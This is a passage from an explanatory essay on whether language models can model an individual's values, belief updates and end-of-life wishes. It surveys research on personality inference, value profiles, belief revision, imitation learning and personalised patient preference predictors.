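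The models did best on religiosity and extraversion, which people tend to reveal when they talk about themselves. According to CNews, they had more trouble with hidden anxiety, less obvious motives, attitudes to pleasure and ideas about justice. They also rated people as kinder and more honest than their questionnaire scores indicated, and as less narcissistic, manipulative, callous and materialistic. For some measures, the models made better predictions from a shorter, more relevant extract of the interview than from a longer one. The press reports give this ranking without accuracy figures, so even the best predictions might have been mediocre.

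Two of these weaknesses would affect Joan's case. Whether she valued smoking is partly a question about pleasure, which the models judged poorly. And a model that tends to idealise people may give her resolutions more weight than her receipts, whether or not the resolutions were sincere.

Other studies differ on which traits are easy to infer. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), every model's ratings of how outgoing and sociable people are had a negative correlation with people's own ratings. The highest correlation for any item was 0.27, for whether someone tends to be lazy. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) also reports consistent difficulty with extraversion, as well as agreeableness. The first paper used a ten-item questionnaire, and a single item is a noisy measure. The interviews may also have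 differed in how much they revealed about people. Whatever the reason, a builder shouldn't assume that a system will infer a trait well because another system did.

The questionnaires measure stated values. A model that predicted all 38 measures perfectly would predict how Joan would have described her attitude to pleasure, but her children would still have to compare that description with other evidence, such as the 500 packets of cigarettes. Similarly, models given interviews about people's lives couldn't predict how those people would share small sums of money.

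### Value profiles

Another approach is to describe a person's values in ordinary language and test whether the description predicts their ratings. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a sample of someone's past ratings, such as which comments they found hateful or which opinions they held. Gemini wrote a short description of the values that would explain those ratings. A second, smaller model used only this description to predict how the same person would rate new items.

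They measured a profile's usefulness by how much it raised the probability that the second model gave to the person's actual rating. Suppose the model gives Joan's actual rating a probability of 0.40 with no information about her, 0.50 with her profile and 0.55 with the original ratings. On a logarithmic scale, the profile adds ln(0.50/0.40), or 0.22, and the original ratings add ln(0.55/0.40), or 0.32, so the profile keeps 70% of the usable information.

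The real profiles kept more than 70% on all four of the larger datasets. The original ratings always predicted best. Profiles beat demographics except on a survey of American political opinions, where knowing someone's party was very informative. Combining a profile with demographics generally did better than using either alone.

A person can read and correct their own profile, an advantage that the figures don't measure. If Joan's profile included "puts personal freedom above health advice", she could cross it out and write "wishes she could stop". No one can do that with a list of several hundred ratings. But the profile still has Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, which is that many sets of values could explain the same ratings. Gemini chooses between them using its own assumptions about what people are like.

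A profile may also be less personal than it looks. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into two groups and gave each group a shared profile, they kept 51% of the usable information about political opinions and 60% of it in a dataset on offensive chatbot replies. Eight group profiles worked roughly as well as a profile for every individual. On those subjects, an individual's profile mostly showed which group the person belonged to. The groups worked less well for hate speech, where people's differences were harder to sort into types.

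One of the four datasets concerns moral judgements, but it is weaker evidence about individuals than it appears. Its "raters" are values, such as a duty of honesty, and GPT-4 judged whether each one supported or opposed particular acts. A good score means that a model can work out what a given value implies. Predicting a real person's judgements is harder, because people hold many values at once.

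### One person's moral judgements

Most earlier work on moral prediction was about people in general. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces it from ETHICS, a 2020 benchmark that tested whether models' judgements matched common moral opinion, to Delphi, a system trained on 1.75 million judgements, mostly from educated Americans. Such a system could predict that most people think it wrong to smoke beside a baby, but not whether Joan agreed or what she would do when her hostess lit a cigarette.

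Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, found that interviews barely helped GPT-5 predict how individuals would answer dilemmas. An AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, covering ten areas of psychology and following up on whatever seemed unclear or characteristic. The participants then answered 25 everyday dilemmas in which values conflicted and no answer was correct. GPT-5 scored 40.0% when it predicted their answers from the full interview and 39.2% when it had no information about the person. Predicting the majority's answer for everyone scored 40.7%.

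To find out why, Su and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, search the transcripts. For 85% of the wrong predictions on multiple-choice questions, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. In a second search, without being shown anyone's answers, it found relevant passages for about half of the 782 combinations of person and question, but only nine contained an explicit statement about that kind of situation. Following the passages would have given the right answer 35% of the time, compared with 48% for choosing the majority's answer on the same questions.

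So the interviews revealed a lot about character but little about decisions. The follow-up questions raised the model's accuracy in identifying participants' Myers-Briggs types from 33% to 54%, but didn't improve its predictions about the dilemmas. Someone can talk sincerely about loyalty for ten minutes without giving any clue whether she would report a friend who was stealing from work. When the model had good evidence and still got the answer wrong, it tended to predict that people would follow rules, keep the peace and honour every obligation, when they had been more pragmatic. This resembles the flattering portraits in the St Petersburg study.

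The study is small, and language models did the searching, with a second model checking the first. Its margins of error rule out a gain of more than about three points from the interviews, at least for GPT-5 with these dilemmas. If people's answers to such dilemmas also change from week to week, no model could predict them well from an interview. The result still fits the evidence from opinion surveys, where a record helps most when it bears directly on the question. Su and colleagues recommend asking what people did in past conflicts similar to the decision at hand. But their own four fixed questions of roughly this type, including one about a rule the person had broken, didn't improve accuracy either. They also cite work in which models built from years of someone's public comments did better, which is more encouraging for an archive like Joan's.

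Even with the right evidence, the verdict depends partly on the model and how it is prompted. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small changes of wording matter little, but that telling a story from another point of view, or asking for the explanation before the verdict, can change whom a model blames. Most of the changes occur in borderline cases, which are the ones where Joan's family would want help. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models answer a questionnaire on moral concerns while playing various characters. The models differed only modestly in how much their answers changed between characters, but the consistency of their answers as a single character varied more than tenfold and depended almost entirely on the model family. Two builders using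 the same diaries could therefore produce versions of Joan that differ greatly in consistency because they chose different model families.

### Values in conflict

To make decisions for Joan, a proxy needs to know how much each of her values counts against the others, as well as what those values are. Many smokers could agree that they enjoy smoking and don't want to harm anyone, but still disagree about when to smoke because they weigh the two differently.

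Joan's behaviour can give some idea of how she weighs pleasure against harm. Suppose a cigarette always gives her 2 units of pleasure, but does 1 unit of harm when she is alone and 4 when her grandson is in the room. If she smokes alone, then 2 × (weight on pleasure) is greater than 1 × (weight on harm), so harm has less than twice the weight of pleasure. If she doesn't smoke near her grandson, then 4 × (weight on harm) is greater than 2 × (weight on pleasure), so harm has more than half the weight of pleasure. These two observations narrow the ratio of harm's weight to pleasure's to between 0.5 and 2.

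Now suppose that at her husband's wake she smoked with her grandson beside her. That choice would require a ratio below 0.5, and no fixed pair of weights can fit both it and her other choices. Either her weights changed that afternoon or something else was at stake, perhaps the comfort of doing what she and her husband had always done together. A person who knew her would see this at once. A system with a correct list of her values and a single set of weights would have to treat her choice as an error or conclude that she cared less about her grandson than it had estimated.

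The calculation also assumes that Joan was acting on her values each time she smoked. If she smoked alone because of a craving she wanted to be rid of, we can't infer anything about the weights from those evenings, and the upper limit of 2 disappears. Avoiding harm could then have mattered to her ten or a hundred times as much as the pleasure, and the 500 packets would look the same.

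## Following how a person thinks and changes their mind

A complete account of what Joan believed and valued at 45 wouldn't show how she came to drive, at 70, on the bypass she had fought. To explain that, a system would have to know how she responded to new information. If b is a belief she holds now and e is a new piece of evidence, her new belief is U(b, e), where the update rule U is whatever takes her from one belief to the next. A proxy that has learned only b can report what Joan thought when her record ended, but it also needs U to work out what she would make of next year's flood survey.

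Two people can give the same answer today and react differently to the same evidence. Suppose Joan and her sister both put a coin's chance of landing heads at 50%. Joan has seen one head and one tail, while her sister has seen 100 of each. They then watch 16 more tosses, 12 of which land heads. If each goes by the share of heads she has seen, Joan's estimate rises to 13/18, or 72%, and her sister's to 112/216, or 52%. A questionnaire that recorded only "50%" would miss the difference. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses coin tosses in a similar way to separate a language model's current estimate from the weight it gives to evidence.

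People also differ in whom they trust. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence ought to change a probability, multiplies the odds of a claim by the strength of the evidence. To describe someone who gives evidence less than its due, we can add an exponent, α:

new odds = old odds × (strength of evidence)^α

Joan is 80% sure that a new road will flood a meadow, or odds of 4 to 1. A consultant then reports that it won't. Such a report is four times as likely if the meadow is safe, so its strength is 1/4. With α at 1, Joan follows Bayes' rule and her confidence drops to 50%. With α at 0.5 it drops to 67%, and with α at 0 it stays at 80%. She might use an α of 1 for a fellow surveyor and 0.5 for a consultant on the council's payroll. If her diary records only the drop from 80% to 67%, her children can't tell whether she distrusted the consultant or thought the survey was weak evidence,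 and those explanations predict different reactions to his next report.

### The HugAgent test

Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *HugAgent*, tested how well models predict a person's present and revised beliefs. They recruited more than 120 people and kept 54 after quality checks. The topics were healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what people may build where). Participants rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. They then said how hypothetical changes would affect their view, such as keeping camera footage for only two days and checking it only after a problem. Separately, a chatbot interviewed them, asking them to think aloud and following up on what they said. The interview never revealed their answers about the hypothetical changes.

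This produced 1,742 test items. In 356 of them, a model used the interview to infer something the person already believed, such as whether more accurate technology would make cameras more acceptable. In the other 1,386, it predicted the person's ratings after a hypothetical change. These predictions counted as correct if they fell within one point on the 5-point scale or two points on the 10-point scale.

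| | Present belief | Belief after new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Commonest answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Best system | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

For present beliefs, the best systems closed about 62% of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeated their own answers on a retest. For revised beliefs, they closed only 38%. The human rates are uncertain because only 13 people provided usable retests, but even the low end of the margin of error for revised beliefs, 80.9%, was well above any model's accuracy.

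Li and colleagues then varied what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to go on when it predicted revised beliefs.

| Information given to GPT-4o | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person's own interview and survey answers | 63.1% |
| The same person's interview on another topic | 44.6% |
| Demographics only | 39.8% |
| Another person's interview on the same topic | 39.3% |

Always giving the most common answer would have scored 58.2%, which makes the first row less impressive than it looks next to the others. With only demographics or a stranger's interview, GPT-4o did worse than random guessing, so its guesses must have been biased in the wrong direction. Part of the 23-point improvement over demographics therefore comes from removing a bad prior. Some of it probably comes from knowing where the person started, which is knowledge of b and not of U.

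An interview on another topic helped little in predicting revised beliefs and not at all in predicting present ones, where GPT-4o scored 58.6% with the interview and 58.5% with demographics. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match new questions to related passages in the interview and don't pick up how a person reasons in general. The results fit that conclusion, but they would also fit if people have no general way of reasoning. Joan might have weighed evidence about drainage carefully and believed any rumour about medicines. If her relatives couldn't predict her views on medicines from her views on drainage either, the model's failure to do so wouldn't show a flaw in the model.

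Longer interviews also helped less with predicting revised beliefs than present ones. Using the full interview instead of five exchanges raised accuracy on present beliefs by about five points, although the margin of error was wide, but changed accuracy on revised beliefs by less than one point. For each topic, the full interview was the single best length for only two of the 54 people. Accuracy depended more on whether the model saw the few answers in which someone gave a decisive reason. Those answers are hard to find, and a version that retrieved the five exchanges most relevant to the question scored only 51.9%.

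The models were much better at predicting the direction of a change than at predicting whether there would be one. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly judged whether someone's view would change 49.4% of the time, about the same as chance. When it did detect a change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time. It usually erred by predicting no change. A system like this could probably predict that sparing the wetland should soften Joan's opposition to a third bypass, but not whether the change would be large enough for her to notice.

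HugAgent's participants imagined new circumstances and predicted how they would react, but people can be wrong about what would change their minds. They could also have made their reasons sound neater for the interviewer, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The models are also no longer new, as the most recent ones named in the results, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

### Real arguments and real conversations

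In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Participants rated each view on a five-point scale, read three comments from a Reddit forum where people try to change one another's minds, and rated it again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then predicted each person's second rating using their first rating, demographics, personality scores and familiarity with the topic.

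The average error ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 points for Llama 3.3. Five of the six models showed no overall lean towards agreeing or disagreeing, but they predicted small changes too often. People more often kept their original rating, and when they changed it, they tended to change it by more.

This is the opposite of the fault in HugAgent, where models predicted too little change. The difference between the tasks may explain it. HugAgent's hypotheticals altered the policy itself, which is a good reason to reconsider, while three comments from strangers usually aren't. A model that predicts a moderate amount of change for everyone would underestimate the effect of a new policy and overestimate the effect of the comments. This is only a guess, because the models and prompts also differed, but if it is right, models don't reliably predict which evidence changes people's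 minds.

Other results from the same experiment support this. Participants ranked the three comments by how convincing they were, and the models did the same while playing each participant. For every model, the average correlation between the two rankings was close to zero (−0.04 to 0.02). Each model tended to favour the same comments whichever person it was playing, whereas people disagreed about them. Wording also affected some models in ways it didn't affect people. When Gemini 3 Flash was given the statement that everyone should receive a basic income, its simulated participants' support fell by 0.54 points, but it fell by only 0.05 with the opposite statement. Real participants' support fell by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively.

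When the models had to guess the first rating from demographics and personality, they guessed badly, and all six then made systematic errors on the second rating too. Even when they had the first rating, demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", where errors build up because each simulated change of mind is the starting point for the next. They didn't give the models interviews or letters, so a richer record might still help.

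Drift matters most when models talk to one another. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) had 697 groups of four people discuss controversial statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified", and privately rate their agreement before and after. They then simulated the discussions with models given each person's demographics, starting opinion and reasons. The simulated groups converged on a shared opinion far more than the real ones. Fine-tuning small models on the human discussions reduced this excess convergence, but the models' changes of opinion still didn't match people's.

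Chatbots that aren't modelling anyone have a similar weakness. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who debated a chatbot hardly changed their opinions, but the chatbot's position moved clearly towards theirs. If Joan's system has the same weakness, her son could talk it out of an opinion of hers that he had failed to change for thirty years.

*Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A model from the French company Mistral, given a lasting memory and a profile drawn from data on real users, tracked opinions on a social network better than classical formulas did. Those formulas combine opinions by fixed numerical rules and settle smoothly into agreement, while real opinions change abruptly. The paper credits memory with keeping each simulated user consistent over time. Outperforming such formulas is a low bar, but an agent that remembers its earlier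 opinions should at least be less likely to be talked out of them by accident.

Surveys of the same people over several years could provide a better test. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) builds models from the earlier answers of people in a long-running Dutch panel and tests the models on later answers. A model can do well on such data by predicting that nobody changes their mind, so a test of U should score the people who changed separately from those who didn't.

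### The snapshot argument

Better data may not be enough if imitation can capture a person only as they already are. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a trained model's knowledge amounts to a snapshot of its weights. In the 2026 post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that training a model to copy a learner's behaviour won't, in practice, produce a model that learns the way the learner does.

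Byrnes imagines a program that learns to play the Atari game Breakout. A rule in its code keeps adjusting its weights, so it improves the longer it plays. He then supposes that someone trains a network of the kind behind ChatGPT to predict the program's moves over a million rounds of improvement, and then freezes the network's weights. Byrnes doesn't believe the network would keep improving over the next ten million moves and find strategies that weren't in its training data.

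With unlimited computing power, an imitator could search through all possible programs until it found the one with the right learning rule, but a real network can search only among the computations its structure allows. Once its weights are frozen, its temporary activity has to reproduce what millions of weight changes did in the program it is imitating. Byrnes applies this to an ordinary person, Joe. He thinks language models are good at imitating Joe both as he is today and as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he thinks they can't imitate how the month changes Joe, at least not in a way that would carry over to a subject missing from their training data.

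One reply is that a model can write down what it works out and read it later, so what it learns accumulates in text even though the weights stay fixed. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that this will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using notes and long contexts. It also reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, still treats a note at the start of its context as important even when the note has nothing to do with the conversation. If Joan's system had this fault, a note about the neighbour's death could lead it to mention the death in every reply.

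Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text that contains no linear algebra, then given a linear algebra textbook in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't build on the subject, because each idea depends on others it doesn't yet understand, and it has to make sense of the whole book afresh for every token it writes. Any notes it wrote would only add to the text it has to make sense of. A commenter on the post argues instead that a model could learn to write explanations that suit its own way of processing text, with each one making the next easier. Another commenter reports training a small network to imitate a simple learning algorithm for 50 steps and finding that it kept learning up to the hundredth step. That is a toy case, and Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so the question remains open.

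The other reply is to keep changing the weights. Gwern Branwen's essay *Guardian Angels* proposes a personal model that trains on its user's text as it arrives and asks questions to fill the gaps. Byrnes doesn't deny that such a system could learn, but he argues that its learning would come from whatever algorithm changes the weights, not from having imitated a person.

Byrnes's argument has little force for many of the questions Joan's children might ask. A flood survey uses concepts that any current language model already has, and Byrnes says that people can't get very far with this deeper kind of learning in a minute. The argument matters more if the children want to know what Joan would have become. If she had lived another ten years and taken up hydrology, she might have completely changed how she thought about rivers, and a model of her at 75 couldn't develop that new understanding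 just by rereading her old letters.

### Learning as Joan would

A system that keeps learning from notes or new training still might not learn as Joan did. If it reads the flood survey and changes its view of the bypass, the change depends on how the language model weighs evidence and on whatever it has learned about how she did. It may trust an official report that she would have dismissed. Its views can also shift for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) tests for this by asking a model the same question before and after it carries out a task.

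While Joan was alive, she could have told the system each month what she thought, and a fresh b would have corrected any mistakes in U before they built up. After her death, the system has only U to handle anything new.

To learn U, the builder needs examples of Joan changing her mind, each with the old view, what prompted the change, and the new view. Thirty years of email should contain some. A builder could look for them by hand, or ask a living person what has changed her mind and what has failed to. Examples of Joan keeping her view when challenged are just as useful, since models have trouble predicting whether a view will change at all.

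Joan's family could also test the result by comparing three systems. The first would get her archive up to 2005 and then the reports and newspaper articles she read over the next five years. The second would get only the archive, and the third would get the reading and a description of a typical retired surveyor in place of the archive. The family would then ask each system what Joan thought in 2010. If the first predicted her 2010 diaries better than both of the others, it would have captured something about how Joan in particular responded to news. If it matched the second, the test would show only that she hadn't changed much.

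### Thoughts that leave no trace

Even a complete set of letters would leave out most of what went through Joan's mind. Psychologists have two main ways of recording thoughts that people wouldn't otherwise express. In think-aloud studies, people say whatever comes to mind as they work on a problem. In experience sampling, a beeper or phone interrupts them at random moments and they report what they were thinking or doing.

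Experience sampling shows how much of people's thinking goes unsaid. Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert (2010) contacted 2,250 adults through their phones and found that their minds were wandering from what they were doing in 47% of the samples. Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt (2008) gave 30 students beepers and interviewed them about the moment before each beep. The students were silently talking to themselves in about a quarter of the samples, and in about a fifth they reported a definite thought with no words or images. Inner speech occurred in none of some students' samples and in three quarters of another's. A system that generates a stream of inner speech for Joan, as the builders of the Kiriluk model did for Kiriluk, could be inventing a kind of thinking that she rarely did.

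Think-aloud studies come closer to showing how someone reaches a conclusion. Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) reviewed 94 studies and found that thinking aloud didn't change how well people performed, but asking them to explain their thinking did. A builder who wants to record Joan's reasoning should therefore have her talk through a decision as she makes it, and wait until afterwards to ask her to explain it.

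Neither method can capture influences that people don't notice. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason. A model trained on their explanations would reproduce their comments about knit and sheerness but would be no better at predicting which pair they'd pick.

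Some missing thoughts matter much more than others. If Joan daydreamed about Lisbon during council meetings and it never affected anything she did, a proxy can leave it out. But if she spent ten years privately wondering whether she had been unfair to the neighbour, that could have decided what she did about the house. Her letters would be the same either way, so her children couldn't tell from them whether she had wondered, however skilfully they read them. A language model can infer that she probably had doubts because many people in her position would, and it may be right, but that inference is based on other people rather than on her own memories.

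### Values after reflection

Joan's children may want to know what she would have decided after thinking it over properly, which wasn't in her head either. In a 2004 essay on what he called extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. If he knew that, he would ask for box B, so giving him box A would follow his instruction but not his wish. Yudkowsky extended this idea to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

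Correcting a fact needs only a small step from b. For example, Joan might have refused to sell because she believed the neighbour had poisoned her hedge, when in fact it had honey fungus. Becoming more the person she wished to be is a much longer process of many changes of mind, each depending on those before it. Yudkowsky recognised that such an extrapolation could contradict itself or spread out over many possible outcomes, and he wanted a system to act less readily when that happened.

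Paul Christiano offered a more precise version in 2012, under the name indirect normativity. He defined a person's considered values as whatever she would write down after deliberating in an ideal setting, with as much time and computing power as she needed. The definition describes a simulation of her mind, based on a mathematical model of her brain, but nobody would have to run it. An AI system could estimate the result instead. For example, it could easily estimate that Joan wouldn't have concluded that she wanted her grandson to have asthma, however long she thought.

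The house is harder, because the answer could depend on how the reflection went. Suppose Joan rates selling to the neighbour on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 is undecided. Her daughter has an argument for selling worth 3 points, and her son has one against it, also worth 3. Like many people, Joan gives an argument only half its weight if it goes against the side she is already on. If her daughter speaks first, Joan goes from 5 to 8, then back to 6.5, and sells. If her son speaks first, she goes from 5 to 2, then up to 3.5, and keeps the house.

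A system that knew Joan's starting view and her update rule perfectly would predict both of these correctly but still couldn't determine which was her considered answer. Someone would have to decide who speaks first, how many times Joan hears each argument, or whether a more reflective Joan would still halve the weight of arguments she disliked. She might have had views on these choices, and her children could look for them in the diaries. But she died before anyone raised the question of the house, and she never heard either argument.

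## Deciding on a person's behalf

Joan's children have to decide about the house without knowing what she would have concluded. Families of hospital patients who can't speak for themselves make similar decisions every day, often within hours. They do this without simulating the patient's brain, and researchers have measured how often they get the patient's wishes right. An artificial proxy could be useful without being perfect, but anyone who proposes one should compare it with the relatives it would advise or replace.

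Suppose a stroke had left Joan unconscious in the last weeks of her life, and a doctor had asked her daughter whether to put her on a ventilator. Under the standard of substituted judgement, the daughter should choose what Joan would choose if she could, even if the daughter would want something different for herself. If Joan had left clear instructions, they would come first. If nobody knew enough about her wishes to guess, the doctors would fall back on her best interests. Most people never write an advance directive, the document that records such instructions, so the decision often depends on a guess.

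### How often relatives are right

The best-known estimate comes from a 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler. They pooled 16 studies of surrogates, the people who decide for patients. The studies put 151 imaginary scenarios to 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months recovery looks unlikely. Patients said whether they would want doctors to restart their heart if it stopped, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across all the scenarios, surrogates were right in about 68% of 19,526 comparisons.

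The usual ways of making surrogates more accurate didn't seem to help. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report that surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin, and that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no difference overall. Several studies found that doctors did worse than relatives. Surrogates' true accuracy could be below 68%, because relatives making real decisions are under more stress than volunteers answering a questionnaire.

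Later estimates are similar. A 2024 review of dementia research, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median agreement of 71%, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%. It also lists a small 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were much more accurate, so there is some evidence that talking helps.

Agreement can be high even when surrogates know little about the individual. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a 2013 study of 200 pairs, asked about treatments for stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a rule that said yes for everyone would have beaten them. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

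kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Surrogates, like patients, said yes 97.5% of the time. If they had said yes at random at that rate, they would still have agreed with patients in 0.975² + 0.025², or 95.1%, of cases. They actually agreed in 96%, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For a question about joining a certain kind of clinical trial, kappa was −0.02.

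Spouses also misjudge each other's wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over about their partners' wishes, and more than 80% felt they knew them rather well or very well. Yet 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation. When asked whether their partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment with little hope of recovery, 81.3% were right, 8.4% were wrong and the rest didn't know. Since 94.6% of the participants would refuse it themselves, assuming that everyone would refuse would again have been more accurate than relying on a husband or wife.

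Surrogates sometimes err because they project their own preferences onto the patient. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020), found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Some of the mismatch between a surrogate's choice and the patient's may come from different attitudes to risk. Joan's daughter could know exactly how her mother felt about hospitals and still choose the ventilator because she is more cautious than her mother.

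### Predicting from people like the patient

Since the common answer does so well, a computer might match relatives without any information about the patient's character. Shalowitz and colleagues tested this with a simple rule that didn't even use the patient's age. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier, but the comparison between them is fair.

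In 2014 Annette Rid and Wendler developed the idea into the Patient Preference Predictor. They proposed a large survey asking people which treatments they would want in various circumstances, along with facts such as age, sex, religion and education. A program would then estimate what a patient with the same characteristics would choose. Funer and Hempeler (2026) explain in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that Rid and Wendler saw three possible uses for it. Families and doctors could treat the estimate as one more thing to discuss, as a default that any surrogate can reject by objecting, or as a default that stands unless someone has a compelling reason against it. A program that is wrong three times in ten could still help a discussion, but it would be hard to justify requiring a family to give a compelling reason for rejecting its estimate.

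Philosophers objected that even an accurate estimate might rest on facts the patient would consider irrelevant. If most retired surveyors would refuse a ventilator, that is evidence that Joan, a retired surveyor, would refuse one too, but she probably would not have given her profession as a reason. She might also have cared how other people worked out her wishes, and preferred that her daughter decide even if her daughter got it wrong and a computer would have got it right.

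### A model trained on the patient's own words

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a version of the patient preference predictor that would use evidence from the individual. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state since a cardiac arrest six months earlier. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The original predictor might predict that most young women like her would refuse it. The personalised version, the P4, would be a language model fine-tuned on her own text, and it might predict that S would want the feeding to continue.

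The training material could include emails, social media posts, transcripts of conversations with doctors, and answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. Patients could also play games that make them trade one outcome against another, such as a longer life against a more independent one. Builders could give medical sources more weight by repeating them more often in training. The P4 would estimate which treatment S would choose, how sure she would be, and how much say she would want her family to have.

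The proposal drew fifteen responses in one journal alone. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to the criticisms in detail in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

### Whether a prediction can replace consent

Joan makes a decision when she signs a form refusing a ventilator, but nobody makes one when a model calculates a 95% probability that she would refuse. Similarly, a shop can't charge her for a hat just because it correctly predicts that she would buy one. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who pointed out that a directive like Joan's is an act as well as evidence of what someone wants. It can carry moral weight that a prediction lacks, however accurate the prediction is.

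The P4's proposers concede much of this. In a 2025 reply, which Funer and Hempeler summarise, they agreed that respecting someone's autonomy means more than satisfying her preferences. They placed the options on a spectrum, with a directive above an inference about her wishes, and that inference above a judgement of her best interests. The 2026 paper doesn't treat consent as a separate objection, but it answers the related complaint that the money would be better spent on directives. Decades of campaigns have persuaded few people to write them, and Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning changes the treatment people get at the end of life.

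They also discuss a critic's suggestion that the model could draft a directive while the person can still correct and sign it. That would avoid the objection altogether, because Joan's signature would make the prediction her own decision. It would not help someone like S, who collapsed without warning.

### Old words and missing reasons

Social media posts are poor evidence of what people want, because many people post the version of their lives they want others to see. Earp and colleagues reply that builders can use interviews and medical records instead, and should leave out anything the patient asks them to. They add that people also try to make a good impression when they fill in a directive, perhaps by playing up religion or devotion to family.

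A model could include text from last month, whereas a directive may be many years old. But recent text helps only if it bears on the decision, and a large body of older writing can outweigh it, as happened with the model of Dennett. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. No proxy, whether a relative or software, can do much about such changes.

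Georg Starke and Ralf Jox object that a language model can't understand and apply a patient's own reasoning, which they think respect for the patient's autonomy requires. Earp and colleagues answer that a family can use a reliable report that Grandpa would refuse treatment even if nobody knows why. Relatives' low accuracy in predicting patients' wishes suggests that they don't often know the reasons either. A P4 could also offer reasons for people to check, such as a 1990 email in which a man, moved by a friend's father's stroke, wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that.

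That email would be excellent evidence if it exists, but a fine-tuned model can't show where it learned something, and it could make up an email in the right style. Even a real email might not have influenced the prediction it accompanies. The reply therefore depends on connecting the model to a searchable archive where the family can read the message themselves.

Another critic, Ben Schwan, asked whether the P4 should predict the choice a patient would make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second. If Joan would have refused a drip that could save her life because she was terrified of needles, they would want the model to recommend the drip. This is a reasonable goal, but it makes the model harder to test. Researchers score predictions against what people say they would choose, so recommending the drip would count as an error. To score the model against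 Joan's values, someone would first have to decide whether those values included her fear, which is the same problem as deciding whether she valued smoking.

### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalisation fails whatever the archive contains. If Joan wrote to her sister that she never wanted to be on a ventilator, her family should read the message itself. They could see when she wrote it and what prompted it, and judge whether she was joking. Fine-tuning loses most of this context. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will fill the gap from its general training, so it becomes a population predictor that sounds like Joan. Marchegiani imagines a model predicting that someone would refuse life support because she orders Chinese food and watches horror films, habits she shares with other people who refuse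 it. Her family might mistake the prediction for a judgement based on her values.

She proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the archive for relevant statements and show them word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment. Relatives and doctors would interpret them.

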